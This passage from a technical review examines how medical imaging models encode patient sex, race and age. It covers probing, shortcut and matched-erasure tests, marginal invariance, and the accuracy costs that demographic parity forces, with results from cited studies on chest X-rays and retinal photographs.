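The model's answer is an average of the answers that would be right for each group *a*, weighted by how likely the patient is to belong to that group. Nearly all the weight goes to the right answer if the image reveals the group, but otherwise every patient gets roughly the same blend. A model reading retinal photographs cannot fully account for a real difference between the sexes unless it is given the patient's sex. If that difference matters for a disease, even a crude recorded category is better than none.

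Finally, a model that learns group differences by itself can also learn differences caused by labelling errors. Jones and Glocker tested this by relabelling a random 25% of the diseased patients in one group as "healthy" to simulate underdiagnosis. The false labels did no significant damage where the group was hard for networks to recognise (an AUROC below 0.9), because the model applied what it had learned from the correctly labelled group to everyone. Where the group was easy to recognise, accuracy fell, mostly for the underdiagnosed group, because the model had learned a separate rule for those patients that missed their disease. Chest X-rays reveal the most about a patient's group and are among the images that hospitals most often label with error-prone software.

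## How to find out what a model encodes and what it uses

A model that can recognise a patient's group can treat that group differently, but it may not do so. To find out, an auditor has to measure whether the model's representation reveals the patient's age, sex or recorded race, whether its risk scores depend on that information, and whether that dependence makes its errors unequal. Experiments since 2023 have shown that a representation can reveal race without leading to biased diagnoses, although researchers have often assumed otherwise. Two of these experiments offer ways to test directly whether risk scores depend on such information.

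Many of these experiments use foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge image collections, usually not for one particular diagnosis. A developer can freeze such a network (keep its weights fixed) and train only a small disease classifier on its representations.

### Probing the representation

The auditor freezes the diagnostic model, runs every image through it and stores the representations. The auditor then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the patient's sex from the stored representations, and tests it on patients not used in training. Other probes do the same for race and age. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the probe predicts about as well as chance.

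For age, the natural measure is the average error in years, which needs a baseline to be meaningful. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) gives two baselines for a network trained to detect pleural effusion on chest X-rays. Guessing the average age for every patient gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained specifically to estimate age gave an error of 6.4 years. The probe on the effusion network had an error of 11.9 years. The effusion network therefore encoded some information about age, but the probe achieved only about a quarter of the age-trained network's improvement over guessing.

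A high probe score is easy to obtain but hard to interpret, as Glocker and colleagues showed by probing four networks for race. Two of the networks had learned nothing about disease. One had been trained to classify everyday photographs, and the other was untrained, with random weights.

| Network (tested on CheXpert X-rays) | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
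| Trained to detect disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The figures are AUROCs for telling each group from the other two. A network trained on photographs of everyday objects cannot have learned to look for race in X-rays, yet a probe could predict race from its representation as well as from the disease detectors' representations. The image contains information about race, and almost any way of turning the image into numbers preserves some of it. The probe learns to use that information because it is trained on race labels.

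Even when a diagnostic model's representation contains information about a patient's group, the prediction layer may ignore it. Suppose a representation has only two numbers, z₁ and z₂, the risk score depends on their sum, and group membership can be read from their difference. A patient with the numbers (3, 1) and a patient with (1, 3) belong to different groups but get the same score. A probe would still separate the two groups perfectly because it learns its own weights for the two numbers. Because a model can use only the information its representation contains, but may not use all of it, Glocker and colleagues compare a probe to a medical test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity.

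Probes can miss information that a model encodes. Most are linear, meaning that they take a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, and they can't detect information that takes a more complicated formula to read. After Sharma removed the directions for age and sex from the representations of retinal models, linear probes did no better than chance. But a small neural network could still tell patients over 60 from younger ones, with an AUROC of 0.715 for one model, compared with 0.722 before the removal. A negative probe result is therefore reassuring only if the probe is at least as flexible as the diagnostic classifier.

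### What the diagnosis itself gives away

Part of any probe score may come from the disease, as in the example cohort, where the diagnosis alone gives away the group with an AUROC of 0.575. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give the general formula for a disease with prevalence p₁ in one group and p₂ in the other:

AUROC = ½ + ½ |p₁ − p₂|

The formula follows from drawing one patient at random from each group and guessing that the diseased one belongs to group 1. In the example cohort, where prevalence is 20% in group 1 and 5% in the other group, the chance that only the group 1 patient is diseased is 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19, and the guess is then right. In 77% of draws both patients have the same diagnosis, so the guess is a coin toss, which adds half of 0.77, or 0.385. The total chance of a correct guess is 0.575. A perfect disease detector could not have a lower figure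 without misdiagnosing some patients.

Petersen and colleagues simulated two groups and gave each a random prevalence between 10% and 90% for every disease. The more diseases they included, the more accurately a patient's group could be guessed from the diagnoses alone. A model that produces 14 scores for each X-ray, as Glocker's does, would therefore reveal more about the group than a model for one disease, even if neither made mistakes.

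But the simulation exaggerates the effect. Two random prevalences from that range differ by about 27 percentage points on average. In CheXpert, 41% of White patients' X-rays and 33% of Black patients' X-rays are labeled as showing pleural effusion, and the formula gives an AUROC of only 0.54 for that difference. When Gichoya's team predicted race from all the diagnoses attached to a chest X-ray, they reached an AUROC of at most 0.61. Glocker's probes reached 0.78 to 0.80, so the diagnoses do not explain most of what those networks encoded.

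An auditor can check whether a representation holds information about the group beyond what the diagnosis reveals by training and testing probes separately on patients with the disease and patients without it. If the representation contained only the diagnosis, the probes would score 0.5 in both cases. He et al. show why comparing an ordinary probe's score with the formula's figure is not enough. They tried to remove from chest X-ray representations any information about whether the patient had a chest tube, which is strongly linked to a collapsed lung. An ordinary probe then did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, which suggested that the tube was well hidden, but a probe could still detect it among patients with the same diagnosis. An ordinary probe score above the formula's figure proves that the representation holds extra information about the group, but a score below it does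 not rule this out.

Probing among patients with the same diagnosis answers a more specific question about what a model encodes, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) makes the same point about microscope images of tissue. It treats predictable demographics as a sign of where a model could use them, and therefore where to test whether it does.

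### Whether predictions depend on the encoded information

Glocker and colleagues tried three ways to determine whether a model uses the demographic information it encodes. They trained networks on 76,205 chest X-rays from CheXpert and 110,280 from MIMIC-CXR, tested them on other patients from the same collections, and set the thresholds to give a false positive rate of 20% across all patients.

The analysis began with the test data. For the label "no finding", a false positive is an ill patient whom the model classifies as healthy. This happened to 23% of ill Black patients in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR, compared with 20% and 19% of ill White patients. The researchers then redrew the test sets so that the racial groups were equally large and had similar ages and disease rates. The rates for Black patients fell to 20% and 21%, so most of that gap came from the makeup of the original test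 sets. The gap for pleural effusion in CheXpert stayed at six percentage points. The model detected 71% of effusions in Black patients and 77% in White patients before the redrawing, and 72% and 78% after it.

Next, they trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. If race were useful for detecting disease, adding race labels should have changed the network's AUROC for disease, but it stayed about the same. This could also mean that the ordinary network was already using race. But a probe predicted race from the ordinary network much less well than the combined network predicted it, with an AUROC about 0.17 lower.

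Finally, the team looked at the directions along which the representations varied most. In the combined network, sex dominated the first direction, disease the second, and race the third and fourth. These directions are at right angles, so the network encoded race and sex strongly but largely separately from disease. In the ordinary network, the team saw no obvious pattern for race or sex, although younger patients clustered near "no finding".

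Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the networks used race, but they were cautious because looking at plots can miss weak links. A statistical test did find that the network's output for pleural effusion was distributed differently in Black and White patients, and the gap in sensitivity remained for that same label.

The same team soon published a less reassuring result in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023). They compared an ordinary network with a proprietary foundation model trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays. They made 12 comparisons between sexes and racial groups along the three directions that mainly captured disease. Ten showed significant differences in the foundation model, and four did in the ordinary network. Classifiers built on the foundation model also had larger performance gaps between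 groups. Their sensitivity minus false positive rate was 6.8% to 7.8% below average for women on "no finding" and 10.7% to 11.6% below average for Black patients on pleural effusion.

In this comparison, the network that encoded more demographic information also performed more unequally. But there were only two networks, which differ in many other ways, and the foundation model was also less accurate overall. A probe finds the group anywhere in the representation, whereas this analysis measured group information along the directions that encode the disease, where the prediction layer is most likely to pick it up.

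### Encoding strength is a poor guide to use

A more direct approach is to remove an attribute from the representation and see whether the diagnosis gets worse. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this for 24 patient attributes: age, sex, race, body mass index and 20 illnesses taken from hospital records. It tested each attribute with six frozen foundation models and ten findings, for a total of 1,440 combinations, using 230,697 X-rays of 60,518 patients from MIMIC-CXR.

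For each combination, they fitted a linear function to predict each number in the representation from the attribute, then subtracted the predictions. They trained a new classifier for the finding on what was left. The drop in AUROC from the original classifier to the new one measures how much the original depended on the attribute.

| Attribute | How well a probe reads it | Average loss of AUROC when removed |
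|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUROC 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | AUROC 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Age | 56% of the variation | 0.012 |
| Heart failure | AUROC 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to read but had almost no effect on the predictions, while heart failure was harder to read and mattered most. The loss was best predicted by how strongly the attribute was associated with the finding in the data, measured as an odds ratio. In the example cohort, the odds of disease are 200 to 800 in group 1 and 50 to 950 in group 2, an odds ratio of 4.75. Across the 1,440 combinations, the odds ratio accounted for 51% of the variation in the loss. Among the attributes with two categories, knowing how strongly the model encoded the attribute added only 0.6 percentage points. The order of the attributes was nearly the same in all six models, so it seems to come from the data and not from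 the design of any one network.

This fits how ordinary training works, since an attribute unrelated to the finding does not reduce a classifier's error, however clearly it shows.

Kim and colleagues then tested whether removing attributes made performance more equal. The AUROC gap between the best-served and worst-served of four racial groups averaged 0.069. In the six models where they tried removal, taking out race changed the gap from 0.071 to 0.070, and taking out heart failure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) widened it to 0.079. Much of the gap may be noise from small groups, because the groups' average AUROCs were close, ranging from 0.752 to 0.767. In another dataset, *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) did find that removing demographic information narrowed the gaps in underdiagnosis between age groups.

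Like a linear probe, the method misses information encoded nonlinearly. After the removal, a small neural network could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, so a more complex classifier might use them. The team repeated the test for five attributes with a nonlinear method and got the same order, with sex and race last. But all the data came from one Boston hospital, and many of the X-rays were taken at the bedside of very ill patients. The average over ten findings could also hide a larger effect of race on one of them.

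Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, froze Rad-DINO, a foundation model with 12 layers, and trained classifiers for eight labels on features from different sets of layers. They evaluated the classifiers on MIMIC-CXR images resampled so that demographic groups were equally represented and disease rates stayed the same. They then used probes to measure how much demographic information each version held.

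Features from layers 2 to 5 encoded race least strongly, with an AUROC of 0.88 for Black patients, compared with 0.95 for layers 9 to 12. Yet the version using these early layers had some of the largest gaps between groups. A version using layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 had comparably large gaps and encoded race almost as strongly as the late layers, so the gaps did not consistently rise or fall with how strongly race was encoded. The study covers four versions of one model and reports only AUROC, so it cannot establish a general rule, but it does show that an auditor cannot use probe scores to rank models by fairness.

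That is hard to reconcile with the MIT team's finding that the models which predicted demographics best also had the largest gaps. The studies vary the encoding in different ways, and a correlation across separately trained models may reflect other differences between them.

Software that runs many checks at once still requires judgment. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents a package of about 20 shortcut detectors and tests 13 of them. Twelve could run on artificial data. Three of the detectors reported a shortcut every time in artificial data that contained none, and four never reported one, even when the team had planted a strong shortcut. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree removed the false alarms. On real chest X-rays, five to eight of the 13 detectors flagged sex, depending on the model and hospital, but these counts include the three that always reported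 a shortcut in the artificial data.

### Shortcut testing

Brown and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed a way to test whether encoding affects fairness. Instead of inspecting one model, they trained a family of models that encoded age to different degrees and checked whether fairness changed along with the encoding. The procedure, which they call shortcut testing, has five steps:

1. Choose a fairness measure. Brown and colleagues used the change in sensitivity and false positive rate with age. A value of zero means that neither changes with age, and a value of 0.02 means a difference of about 22% per decade of life.
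2. Add a second output to the network that predicts the patient's age from the same representation as the diagnosis.
3. Train the network many times, changing how strongly the age output influences the shared weights. A positive setting makes the representation encode age more strongly. A negative setting pushes information about age out, as in adversarial training.
4. For each trained model, measure its diagnostic AUROC, its fairness and how well a new probe can read age from it.
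5. Check across all the models whether those that encode age more strongly are less fair. Models with a poor AUROC, here below 0.8, do not count.

The team trained 125 models per task, using 25 settings with five random starting points for each. They tried the test first on pleural effusion in the NIH chest X-rays, where patients with the condition were three years older on average than those without. They then left some patients out of the training data to make two more versions, one with an age difference of 11 years and one with a difference of roughly zero. If the test works, the link between encoding and unfairness should be strongest in the data with the largest age difference and absent in the balanced data.

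| Task | Attribute | Link between encoding and unfairness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | Age | 0.22 | Shortcut |
| Effusion, 11-year age difference | Age | 0.67 | Strong shortcut |
| Effusion, balanced ages | Age | −0.12 | None detected |
| Enlarged heart, CheXpert | Race | 0.47 | Shortcut |
| Acne, skin photographs | Age | 0.18 | None detected |

The third column is a rank correlation, with signs set here so that a positive number means models that encoded the attribute more strongly were less fair. The effusion results matched what the team expected.

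They also provide some of the clearest evidence against judging a model by how well a probe can predict age from it. Some models trained on the balanced data encoded age as well as some trained on the data with the 11-year difference, with probe errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years in both groups. Yet error rates differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life in the balanced models and 47% in the others.

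The test is also useful when it finds no shortcut, as with acne. Patients with acne were almost 19 years younger on average than the other patients, the model encoded age strongly, and it missed acne much more often in older people. This suggested that the model was using age as a shortcut. But changing how strongly the model encoded age did not reliably change its fairness, so removing age would probably have been the wrong remedy. Acne may look different in older people, or the training data may have contained too few of them.

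The difference between the verdicts is smaller than the table suggests, however. The correlation was 0.22 for the original effusion data, which was statistically significant, and 0.18 for acne, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). A few more models could have made the acne correlation significant. Brown and colleagues say that the test can show whether a shortcut is present, but not how much harm it does.

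The test also requires retraining the model, which takes a lot of work and is impossible for a hospital that buys a finished product. It can mislead if the settings do not change the encoding much or if some groups are too small to measure fairness reliably. Its results apply only to the chosen fairness measure.

Brown and colleagues accept some use of age, because they recognize that ignoring real differences in risk can make a model worse. They define a shortcut as an effect of an attribute, such as age or race, that changes fairness without considerably improving performance. Their results for race and enlarged hearts fit that definition well, because some models in the family were fairer than the original and just as accurate. The effusion results fit it less clearly, since the models that encoded less information about age were slightly fairer but also less accurate.

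### The matched erasure test

Sharma's test doesn't require retraining the backbone, and it starts from the kind of result that Kim's team obtained. If removing age from a model's representations makes the model worse at detecting glaucoma, two explanations could account for the same drop in performance. Age may have helped because the patients with glaucoma in the data were older, which Sharma calls a shortcut. Or glaucoma may change the eye in some of the same ways as ageing, so that removing signs of age also removes signs of the disease, which Sharma calls an overlap.

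To test why a model uses age, researchers can pair each diseased patient with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age is within two years, so that age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis. If age helped the model only by indicating who was likely to be ill, removing age information should no longer reduce accuracy. It should still reduce accuracy if the disease and ageing leave similar marks on the images.

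Sharma uses a method called erasure, which deletes the directions for sex and age from every representation. The direction for sex is the difference between the average representations of men and women, and the direction for age is the difference between the averages for patients above and below 60. Sharma then trains a new disease classifier on the edited representations and measures the loss of AUROC.

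Deleting any two directions may reduce accuracy slightly, so the test needs a control. Sharma randomly reassigns the patients' ages and sexes, then erases the directions calculated from these shuffled values. Subtracting the resulting loss in accuracy from the loss caused by erasing the real directions gives the excess loss. Because one set of pairs might give an unusual result by chance, Sharma repeats the whole comparison with 20 different sets.

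Sharma applied it to six foundation models, three for retinal photographs and three for chest X-rays. The glaucoma data came from two public collections, PAPILA and ODIR-5K, and the chest X-rays came from the NIH.

| Task | Loss on all patients | Excess cost, pairs of the same age | Excess cost, pairs of the same age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | 0.032 to 0.090 | None | Not tested |
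| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | 0.008 to 0.022 | Up to 0.008 | Under 0.001 |
| Enlarged heart, X-ray | 0.016 to 0.026 | 0.002 to 0.008 | Under 0.001 |
| Pleural effusion, X-ray | 0.013 to 0.022 | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 |

PAPILA had the largest loss, 0.090 for one model, but the loss was no longer detectable when Sharma compared 79 pairs of the same age. The classifiers had not depended entirely on age, because they still detected glaucoma with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.80 in the paired eyes, where age and sex alone did no better than chance.

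When pairs were matched only on age, erasing the demographic attributes slightly reduced all three models' performance on enlarged hearts, which would have looked like a biological overlap. The reduction disappeared when the pairs were also matched on sex. More than 1,490 pairs remained, so a smaller sample does not explain the change. An auditor who erases several attributes therefore has to match on all of them.

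Sharma's results also agree with Kim's on encoding. On PAPILA, the model that lost 0.090 encoded age less strongly than the one that lost 0.057.

### How much the matched test can detect

A test that finds no overlap anywhere is informative only if it would have detected an overlap that existed. Sharma checked this by introducing known effects. Making the healthy comparison group younger nearly doubled the loss on all patients, from 0.030 to 0.058 for one model, but barely changed the excess loss in the pairs, as it should. Shifting the representations of diseased eyes in the direction of old age created an artificial overlap, and the test detected it.

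The test also gave false alarms. In one of the two models Sharma used for this check, a planted age shortcut looked like an overlap in three of six attempts, with a false excess cost of up to 0.005. Sharma therefore treats 0.005 as the smallest effect the test can resolve.

The test underestimates real overlaps, so the 0.005 limit does not rule one out. When Sharma planted a moderate overlap in the ODIR-5K data, the loss on all patients rose from 0.022 to 0.081, but the excess loss in the pairs was only 0.004, below the limit. A stronger overlap raised the loss on all patients to 0.125 and the excess loss to 0.007. The classifier had rebuilt most of the erased information from other parts of the representation. Glaucoma and ageing could therefore share a fair amount of visible change without the test reliably detecting it.

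The PAPILA result depends on 79 pairs, too few to match on sex as well. The test does not account for which hospital or scanner produced an image, and software extracted the ODIR-5K and NIH labels from text. Neither retinal dataset records ethnicity, and Sharma did not test race on the chest X-rays, so the results provide no evidence about race, the attribute that started the debate.

Findings about a frozen model may not hold after further training. Sharma retrained part of one retinal model on PAPILA. Its AUROC for glaucoma stayed at about 0.83, but the correlation between its glaucoma score and age among healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. On the larger ODIR-5K dataset, the same procedure raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.91 and the correlation only from 0.11 to about 0.15. Auditors should therefore test the version of the model that will be used on patients.

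### Shortcut or legitimate risk information?

Sharma concludes that every loss in the table was due to a demographic shortcut, and calls this a fairness problem because the models would flag a healthy older patient. Petersen and colleagues' argument suggests instead that the models were using real information about risk.

The test cannot distinguish between these readings. In the example cohort, 200 people in group 1 and 50 in group 2 have the disease. Pairing each of them with a healthy person from the same group produces a sample in which half of each group is ill. Knowing the group then no longer helps predict disease, so erasing it does not reduce performance. Pairing removes the difference in prevalence but does not show whether that difference exists in the whole population or only among the patients who reached the hospital.

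The matched test shows only that the erased information helped mainly through prevalence and not, as far as the test can detect, through what the disease looks like. Calling that a shortcut adds a judgment that the prevalence in the data is misleading. For cataract, erasing age and sex lowered the three retinal models' performance by 0.010 to 0.012 on all patients and by essentially nothing on pairs of the same age. Sharma calls the same pattern a shortcut in the case of effusion, but describes cataract as an age-related disease without a shortcut, noting that the models still detected it almost perfectly in the pairs.

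Another of Sharma's checks, which needs only the model's scores, is open to a similar objection, because a model with no shortcut can fail it. The check looks for higher scores in healthy older patients than in healthy younger ones. Sharma argues that a real link between age and disease cannot explain such a gap, since none of these patients is ill. But the diagnosis is not an input to the model. A well-calibrated model should give an 80-year-old a higher risk of glaucoma than a 45-year-old with the same ambiguous optic disc, and some of those 80-year-olds will be healthy. Using age correctly will therefore cause more false alarms among healthy older patients, which is a real harm to them.

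For PAPILA, Sharma's reading is stronger, because part of the age difference that the models used came from how researchers chose the participants. The chest X-ray results are harder to interpret. Patients with an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs were about five years older than the others, which is plausible for conditions that become more common with age. Without knowing how often these conditions occur at each age among a hospital's own patients, nobody can tell whether the models relied on age too much, too little or about the right amount.

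A hospital can look that up in its own records and compare the result with the training data, if the developer discloses enough about the data. It can also calculate the model's AUROC among diseased and healthy patients of the same age and sex. This is useful whichever reading is correct, because it is closer to what the model adds for a doctor who already knows the patient's age. For the retrained model on PAPILA, the AUROC was about 0.83 on all eyes and between 0.72 and 0.74 on eyes matched for age.

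## Requiring representations that do not reveal the group

Marginal invariance, which removes all trace of the patient's group from the representation, suits few diagnostic tasks because it forces the model to call the same share of every group positive, even when one group has more disease.

### The definition and what follows from it

Let Z be the representation of a randomly chosen patient and A the patient's group. Marginal invariance requires Z and A to be statistically independent, written Z ⊥ A. For every group *a* and every region S of the space of possible representations,

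P(Z in S | A = a) = P(Z in S)

Marginal invariance requires a model's representations to have the same distribution in every group, so if 3% of women's images fall in some region of the representation space, 3% of men's must too. "Marginal" means that the condition applies to all of a group's patients together, diseased and healthy. If a representation met the condition exactly, no probe, even a nonlinear one, could use it to identify a patient's group better than chance.

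Demographic parity follows in three steps, for any prediction layer *h* and threshold τ.

1. Choose any range of scores, such as 0.3 to 0.4. The patients who score in this range are those whose representations lie in one particular region, the set of points that *h* converts to a score between 0.3 and 0.4. Since *h* does not receive the patient's group, the region is the same for everyone.
2. By marginal invariance, the same share of each group lies in that region, so the same share of each group scores between 0.3 and 0.4. The argument works for any range, so all groups have the same distribution of scores.
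3. A positive call is a score in the range from τ to 1. If τ is the same for everyone, the same share of each group gets a positive call.

If a representation is marginally invariant, the share of positive predictions is the same in every group, at every threshold and for every prediction layer trained on the representation. A network that scores 14 findings from one invariant representation must therefore call the same share of each group positive for each finding. The proof requires only that the prediction layer and the threshold not depend on the group, so the backbone may use the group in any way. Petersen et al. and Parikh et al. both base their criticism of marginal invariance on this result.

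The reverse does not hold, because demographic parity at one threshold requires only that the same share of each group score above it. The groups' scores can otherwise be distributed quite differently.

In practice, invariance is approximate. Let Δ be the largest difference, over all regions of the representation space, between the shares of two groups that fall in a region. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) uses two facts about Δ. First, no classifier built on the representation can have a gap in positive calls larger than Δ, because its positive calls correspond to one region. Second, if the groups are equally common, nobody can use the representation to guess a patient's group correctly more than (1 + Δ)/2 of the time. The test in the example cohort called 26% of group 1 and 14% of group 2 positive, so its Δ is at least 0.12. If the groups are equally common,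 guessing "group 1" for each positive result and "group 2" for each negative one would be correct 56% of the time.

A model that diagnoses everyone correctly does worse by this standard. The share of each group it calls positive equals the disease's prevalence in that group, so its Δ is at least 0.15 and it violates marginal invariance.

### The errors that equal rates force

How much accuracy does the requirement cost? Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a minimum. Let p₁ and p₂ be the prevalence in each group, and let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates, the shares of each group's patients who get a wrong result of either kind. Any model that satisfies demographic parity obeys

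e₁ + e₂ ≥ |p₁ − p₂|

The proof needs only some counting. In group 1, let q be the share of patients whom the model calls positive, m₁ the share whose disease it misses and f₁ the share who get a false alarm. The positive calls are the diseased patients, minus the missed ones, plus the false alarms:

q = p₁ − m₁ + f₁, and so p₁ − q = m₁ − f₁

The difference between two shares cannot be larger than their sum, so e₁ = m₁ + f₁ ≥ |p₁ − q|. Likewise, e₂ ≥ |p₂ − q|, where q is the same because of demographic parity. The distances from q to p₁ and p₂ add up to at least |p₁ − p₂|, which gives the bound.

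In the example cohort, the error rates must add up to at least 15 percentage points. The model in the table could otherwise diagnose everyone correctly, so the requirement of equal rates causes every error.

| Called positive in each group of 1,000 | Group 1 (200 diseased) | Group 2 (50 diseased) | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 missed | No errors | 15% and 0% |
| 125 | 75 missed | 75 false alarms | 7.5% and 7.5% |
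| 200 | No errors | 150 false alarms | 0% and 15% |

Every row has 150 errors, but the threshold determines which group they occur in and whether they are missed cases or false positives. If the model flags 125 patients in each group, it finds 63% of the disease in group 1 and all of it in group 2. If it flags 200 in each group, it misses no cases, but 150 healthy people in group 2 are sent for unnecessary tests. At any threshold, at least one group has an error rate no lower than half the difference in prevalence, or 7.5% here.

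The bound counts both groups equally, whatever their size, and can reveal harm that average accuracy hides. Suppose group 2 had only 100 patients, five of them diseased. Calling 20% of each group positive would then cause 15 false alarms among 1,100 patients. The average error would be 1.4%, but 15% of group 2 would get a wrong result. Training that minimises average error under demographic parity would produce this outcome, because a given error rate adds less to the average in the smaller group.

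Zhao and Gordon also show that if the shares of positive calls may differ by d, the minimum sum of the two groups' error rates falls to |p₁ − p₂| − d. A developer who allows a gap as large as the true difference in prevalence may therefore lose no accuracy. When prevalence differs little between the groups, the minimum is small even under exact parity. For pleural effusion in CheXpert, where prevalence differs by eight points between White and Black patients, the two error rates must add up to at least eight points under exact parity. Actual models can do worse than the bound, which also treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad.

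### How training hides the group

Despite this cost, hiding the group in the representation can be useful when a developer shares representations with other organisations. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) considers a developer who does this without knowing how the representations will be used. Under exact marginal invariance, every classifier that those organisations train on the representations without the group as an input satisfies demographic parity, even if they ignore fairness or want to discriminate.

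The best-known way to pursue this is an adversary, which Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, applied to fairness. Besides an encoder (the backbone), a predictor and the adversary, their system has a decoder that tries to rebuild the input. Training works on a combined loss:

L = α·C + β·D + γ·E

C is the error in rebuilding the input, E is the error in predicting the label, and D measures how well the adversary can tell the groups apart. The developer sets the weights α, β and γ. Training alternates between batches that update the adversary to raise D and batches that update the other parts of the model to lower L. Without C and E, the encoder could minimize L by giving every patient the same representation, which would be perfectly invariant but useless for predicting the label.

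The adversary and encoder have to stay balanced during training, because the encoder gets very weak signals about how to improve when the adversary is too good, and uninformative ones when it is poor. Edwards and Storkey sometimes got better results by pausing the adversary when its accuracy rose above a level such as 90%, and pausing the encoder when that accuracy fell below a level such as 60%.

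*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes a gradient reversal layer, placed between the backbone and the adversary, that lets both train in a single step. The layer passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the corrections (gradients) sent back from the adversary by −1. The corrections that train the adversary to recognise the group therefore train the backbone to hide it.

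Distribution matching does without an adversary and penalises the difference between the groups directly. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, used a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy. *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder* (2018) explains it as a comparison of statistics. The method calculates a set of statistics φ for each patient's representation, averages them within each group, and penalises the squared distance between the averages:

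‖ average of φ(z) in group 1 − average of φ(z) in group 2 ‖²

If φ(z) were simply z, the penalty would not detect a difference in spread between two groups with the same average. In practice, developers use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two representations are, to compare very many statistics without calculating each one.

Balunović and colleagues developed a third technique because, when one adversary fails to recover the group, a larger or differently built network might still succeed. They train a separate encoder for each group. Each encoder is a normalising flow, an invertible function that lets the developer calculate how densely a group's patients occupy any point among the representations. The best possible guess of a patient's group is the one with the higher density at that patient's point. A developer can therefore estimate Δ, and with it the most that any adversary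 could achieve, instead of testing one adversary after another.

The guarantee depends on how accurately the developer estimates the distribution of the original data, which is much harder for images than for the tables of loan and insurance data that the technique was designed for. Parikh and colleagues later adapted it to chest X-rays. The technique also requires each patient's group before it can encode anything, so a hospital would have to supply the attribute that the representation is supposed to hide.

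### Similar patients, different representations

Using one encoder per group makes unequal treatment explicit. A network that receives only images can also treat groups unequally if it recognises them from the pixels, and under marginal invariance it often has to. If a model has the same sensitivity s and false positive rate f in both groups of the example cohort, it flags a share of 0.20s + 0.80f in group 1 and 0.05s + 0.95f in group 2. Marginal invariance requires these shares to be equal, which is possible only if s = f, meaning that the model flags diseased and healthy patients at the same rate.

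A useful model that satisfies demographic parity must therefore have a different sensitivity or false positive rate in each group. In the middle row of the table, 75 healthy people in group 2 get a positive result, but no healthy person in group 1 does. If healthy lungs look the same in both groups apart from the signs of group membership, the network can produce this result only by using those signs to give similar lungs different representations. According to Petersen and colleagues, the unequal treatment happens in this encoding step. A probe that examines only the finished representation can't detect it.

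Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found that networks trained towards demographic parity without a constraint on the representation came closer to it by separating the groups and treating them unequally. The networks predicted labels such as "smiling", "young" and "attractive" from photographs of celebrities' faces. Training either penalised the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions or used data with some of the labels changed. With the penalty, stricter enforcement was associated with a linear probe predicting the protected attribute more accurately from the last layer in 71 of 72 combinations of label and attribute.

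To see whether this changed individual decisions, the team trained another network with two outputs, one for the label and one for gender. A weighted sum of the two outputs reproduced a fair network's decisions about as well as a retrained copy of that network did. The team then replaced each person's gender output with the typical value for the other gender and counted how many decisions changed. Up to 30% changed for the fairest networks predicting "attractive", compared with about 7% when a network was retrained from a different random start. Few decisions changed for "smiling", where the penalty had narrowed the gap only slightly.

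This evidence about invariant representations is indirect, because Lohaus and colleagues did not test methods that produce them. They did not expect to find the group in the final layer of networks trained with such methods, and they left open whether it would show in earlier layers. The case against marginal invariance therefore rests mainly on the arithmetic above. Lohaus and colleagues also argue that networks like those they tested probably break US law in areas like employment, education and housing, where courts distinguish disparate treatment (treating people differently because of their group) from disparate impact (a neutral rule with unequal effects). Their legal analysis does not cover medical diagnosis, but it shows why "the model does not encode sex" is a weaker assurance than "the patient's sex did not affect the result".

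### A property of a model on one dataset

Marginal invariance can disappear when the same model moves to another hospital. If the model that flags 125 patients in each group is used at a hospital where 10% of each group has the disease, it still misses 37.5% of diseased patients in group 1 and causes no false alarms there, so it flags about 63 patients in 1,000. In group 2 it still finds all 100 diseased patients and also flags 7.9% of the 900 healthy ones, for a total of 171. The model now flags group 2 almost three times as often as group 1.

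The reason is that each group's representations are a mixture of those of its diseased and healthy patients, weighted by prevalence:

P(z | a) = pₐ · P(z | diseased, a) + (1 − pₐ) · P(z | healthy, a)

Training makes the two groups' mixtures match at one particular pair of disease prevalences. Parikh and colleagues show that a change in either prevalence can undo the match, even if diseased and healthy patients look the same as before. Such changes happen in ordinary practice, and the paper gives the examples of new diagnostic criteria that fit one group better and a new contraceptive pill that affects women's risk but not men's.

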